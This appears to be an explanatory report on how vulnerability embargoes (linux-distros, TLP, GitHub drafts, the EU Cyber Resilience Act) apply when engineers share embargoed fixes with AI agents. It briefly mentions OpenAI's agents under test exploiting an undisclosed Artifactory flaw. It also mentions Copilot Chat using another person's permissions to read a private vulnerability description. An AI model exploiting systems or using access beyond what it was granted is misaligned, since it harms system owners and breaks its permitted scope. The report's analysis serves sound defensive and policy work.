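The terms don't mention AI. Openwall's wording was the same in late July 2026 as in April, when Stanley asked about AI services. It still used the label TLP:WHITE, which the protocol dropped in 2022, so nobody seems to have revised this part for some time. Members have taken on jobs that AI models do well. Ubuntu, for example, is responsible for checking whether the same software contains related flaws.

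Debian, another member, voted in August 2026 on its developers' use of AI. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI and encourages contributors to disclose its use, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Contributors make this disclosure with the finished patch, after the model has already processed everything in the prompt.

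Reports sometimes stay on the list past the 14-day cap. According to Openwall, at least one did so in nine of the first ten months of 2026, though sometimes only by a few hours. The longest stay, almost 58 days, was for a report about two programs that start up a computer. It came with a request for a 90-day embargo but was described in the eventual public post as "AI slop". Another long stay ended when the reporter withdrew the report. But some overruns involved real flaws, including a Linux kernel flaw that was due for publication on 31 March and appeared on 7 May, 50 days after distributors first heard of it.

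The cap also covers only the time a report spends on the list. PHP2Shell stayed secret for 71 days, but the list had it for at most about the last two weeks. A cap like this limits how long distributors' engineers and their tools have the details before disclosure, but not how long the upstream project and its AI providers have them.

### Traffic Light Protocol labels

FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, whose current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022. Only the individuals who receive TLP:RED information may know it. Recipients may share TLP:AMBER information with people who need to know it within their organisation and among its clients, TLP:GREEN information within a community, and TLP:CLEAR information with anyone. Version 2.0 added TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation (CISA, *TLP 2.0 User Guide*, 2023).

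An embargoed vulnerability would normally be marked AMBER or stricter. Whether the engineer may show such a message to a cloud agent depends on whether the agent's provider counts as part of the engineer's organisation. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, defines an organisation as a group with formal membership and common policies. An AI company doesn't fit that description well, even if it has signed a contract. It isn't a client either, because clients receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, and here the distributor is the AI company's customer. AMBER allows sharing with clients so that they can protect themselves, and that reason doesn't apply to a supplier.

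This reading would also rule out hosted email and online document storage, where many organisations keep AMBER messages, and few senders would call that a breach. In practice, people often treat a supplier's computers as part of the recipient's own equipment. One could argue for treating an AI service the same way if it only processed the text and then deleted it. That argument is much weaker if the provider keeps prompts for testing, trains on them or forwards them to another company, as some services in the Dragos test did.

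A sender can avoid the argument by adding a note to the label. The linux-distros list, for example, describes its terms as AMBER with tighter limits on sharing. A sender could write "no outside AI services" under the label, or say that they are allowed. Either would be clearer than AMBER+STRICT, which bars sharing with clients but doesn't settle whether a supplier counts as part of the organisation.

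### Draft advisories on GitHub

GitHub's private reporting uses account permissions to control who can open a report, but not what they do with it afterwards. A private report arrives with the status "Triage", and the maintainers can accept it as a draft advisory, which stays private. According to GitHub, repository owners, organisation owners, security managers and administrators can read all of a repository's advisories. They can also invite collaborators to read a particular draft and work on the fix in a temporary private copy of the code.

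These roles can be too broad. In a discussion with maintainers in the spring of 2026, GitHub acknowledged that a project could not give someone access to one repository's advisories without making them an administrator. The security manager role covers a whole organisation. An agent that signs in as an administrator to help with one report may be able to open every other report of an unpatched vulnerability in the repository. GitHub was working on narrower permissions.

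GitHub does not let maintainers run its automated tests in the temporary private copies, because connected apps, automatic notifications or untrusted code could leak details of an embargoed flaw. Several maintainers in the discussion called the missing tests their biggest problem, and some said they used separate private repositories instead. Those repositories can run the tests, but any agent or app with access to them can also run there, so the restriction may move some embargoed fixes to repositories with more readers.

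As of May 2026, GitHub was still exploring AI help with private vulnerability reports. The planned assistant would summarise a report's claims, check whether the functions it names exist, and look for duplicates in GitHub's database of advisories. Only maintainers would see the suggestions, and a person would make every decision. Searching only that database is safer than searching a whole private tracker, but it would miss duplicates of reports that the project is still working on. One maintainer in the discussion of the plan said such duplicates were common.

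It is less clear whether Copilot, GitHub's existing assistant, can read a draft advisory that its user can read. In Legit Security's demonstration, Copilot Chat used another person's permissions to read a vulnerability description in a private project. Until GitHub rules this out, a maintainer should probably assume that an assistant can read whatever its user can.

In its instructions for handling private reports, GitHub also tells maintainers to look at "any disclosure of AI assistance." Such a disclosure helps them judge the quality of a report and can also show whether an AI company may already have details of the flaw.

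### Europe's reporting law

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, meaning companies that sell products with digital elements in the EU, to report vulnerabilities they might have preferred to keep secret. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the full technical rules for products apply. ENISA's reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Stewards, the foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects, will also have to report, but only to the extent that they take part in development (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

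Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it against a system whose owner had not given permission. A failed attempt probably isn't enough, so in October a firewall maker whose product contained PHP would not have had to report the "probing" that the PHP Foundation described, but it would have had to report a confirmed break-in through PHP2Shell.

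ITCKO's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, the 14 days start when a fix or workaround is available. Suppose a phone maker that uses Framelet discovers on day 10 that attackers are exploiting the false width, and the fix comes out on day 30. The early warning is due on day 11, the main notification on day 13 and the final report on day 44. The authorities would know about the flaw for about 19 days before the fix came out. Framelet's developer, an unpaid volunteer, has no duty to report the flaw and no say in the phone maker's report.

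The manufacturer notifies its national response team and ENISA at the same time, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The national team then normally passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold.

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts objected to this arrangement in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to an up-to-date collection of unpatched vulnerabilities, which intruders might steal or governments might use for surveillance. They wanted reports to be due within 72 hours of a fix being available, not within 24 hours of an attack being discovered.

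Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but added safeguards. Article 16 lets a national team delay passing on a report for justified security reasons, but only for as long as strictly necessary. An ongoing coordinated disclosure can be one such reason. The manufacturer can ask for a delay and indicate how sensitive the information is, but the national team decides. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when sharing the details would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the nature of the exploit.

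The outline may still be a useful hint, as the short descriptions in the CyberGym benchmark were. But each exploited vulnerability reported this way is already known to at least one attacker, so stealing the collection would give attackers as a whole less new information than stealing Anthropic's list of unpatched findings.

If all 27 national teams and ENISA held the Framelet report for 19 days, and each had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak would be only about 3%. This estimate treats each recipient as a separate risk, so it leaves out a break-in at the shared platform, which could expose many manufacturers' reports at once, much like the 2013 break-in at Microsoft's bug database.

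China's rule covers many more vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, companies there have had to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. They also must not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, apart from the maker of the affected product. If the phone maker in the example were Chinese and had heard about Framelet's flaw on day 5, it would have to tell the ministry by day 7, three days before anyone discovered an attack.

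It is unclear whether the European definition's "malicious actor" requirement would be met if an AI agent under test exploited an undisclosed flaw in a product, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory, and no person had intended the break-in. The product's maker might still have to report the break-in as a severe incident if it could affect the product's ability to protect important data or functions.

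### The engineer and the cloud agent

An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't promise to keep a secret. The engineer and the employer remain responsible for any promise they made. The main issue is usually whether they have shared the fix with the company that runs the agent, or with anyone else who can read its records.

| Where the agent's model runs | Under linux-distros | Under TLP:AMBER |
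|---|---|---|
| On the distribution team's own machine | Permitted | Permitted |
| On a server that another department can read | Needs the reporter's approval | Permitted if those who can read it need to know |
| At a cloud provider that has agreed not to keep prompts | Needs the reporter's approval | Unclear |
| At a public service that may keep or train on prompts | Needs the reporter's approval | Hard to defend |

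Adapting the fix is a permitted purpose under linux-distros, so the only problem is the choice of AI service. A provider's promise to delete prompts doesn't solve it, because the terms restrict who receives the information, however briefly they keep it. The engineer can ask the reporter for permission. The median embargo is less than a week, so the reporter needs to answer within a day or so, and could save time by stating in the original message which AI services recipients may use. A reporter who found the flaw with a provider's model has little reason to refuse that provider, since it may already hold much of the information.

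Even a local agent can break the embargo terms while adapting a fix. It might search the web for the name of the faulty function, which could hint at the flaw, or send the adapted code to a public build server. Members may not release a fix during the embargo, even if they don't explain what it is for. Cutting off the agent's network access, which also helps against hostile bug reports, would prevent both mistakes.

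If the engineer has already used a cloud service without asking, the terms treat it as a leak. The engineer must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far the information went and explain how the team will prevent another leak. The CNCF's *Embargo Policy*, a template from a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, similarly requires an account of exactly what leaked and to whom. The engineer would struggle to give that account if a router sent the request to companies the engineer can't identify.

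A leak to a provider's server doesn't end the embargo under the linux-distros terms, because it isn't publication. The terms require secrecy until the agreed date or until others have published substantially everything. Bachmeyer, however, would have treated the embargo as broken. The reporter can still bring the date forward after hearing how far the information spread.

On GitHub, what the engineer may do depends on what Framelet's developer asked for in the invitation. Account permissions don't stop a collaborator from copying the draft fix into any tool. If the developer didn't mention AI services, the engineer may reasonably think using one is acceptable, while the developer may be just as sure that it isn't.

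The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't stop the engineer from using an agent, and using one doesn't by itself create a duty to report. But if a customer tells the engineer's employer, which sells its distribution in the EU, that somebody has broken in through the false width, the company has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. The linux-distros terms make no exception for legal duties, so a strict reading would require the reporter's approval first. The reporter may not answer in time, and the company would have to follow the law. Adding a sentence to the terms that permits legally required reports and asks members to tell the reporter when they make one would remove the conflict.
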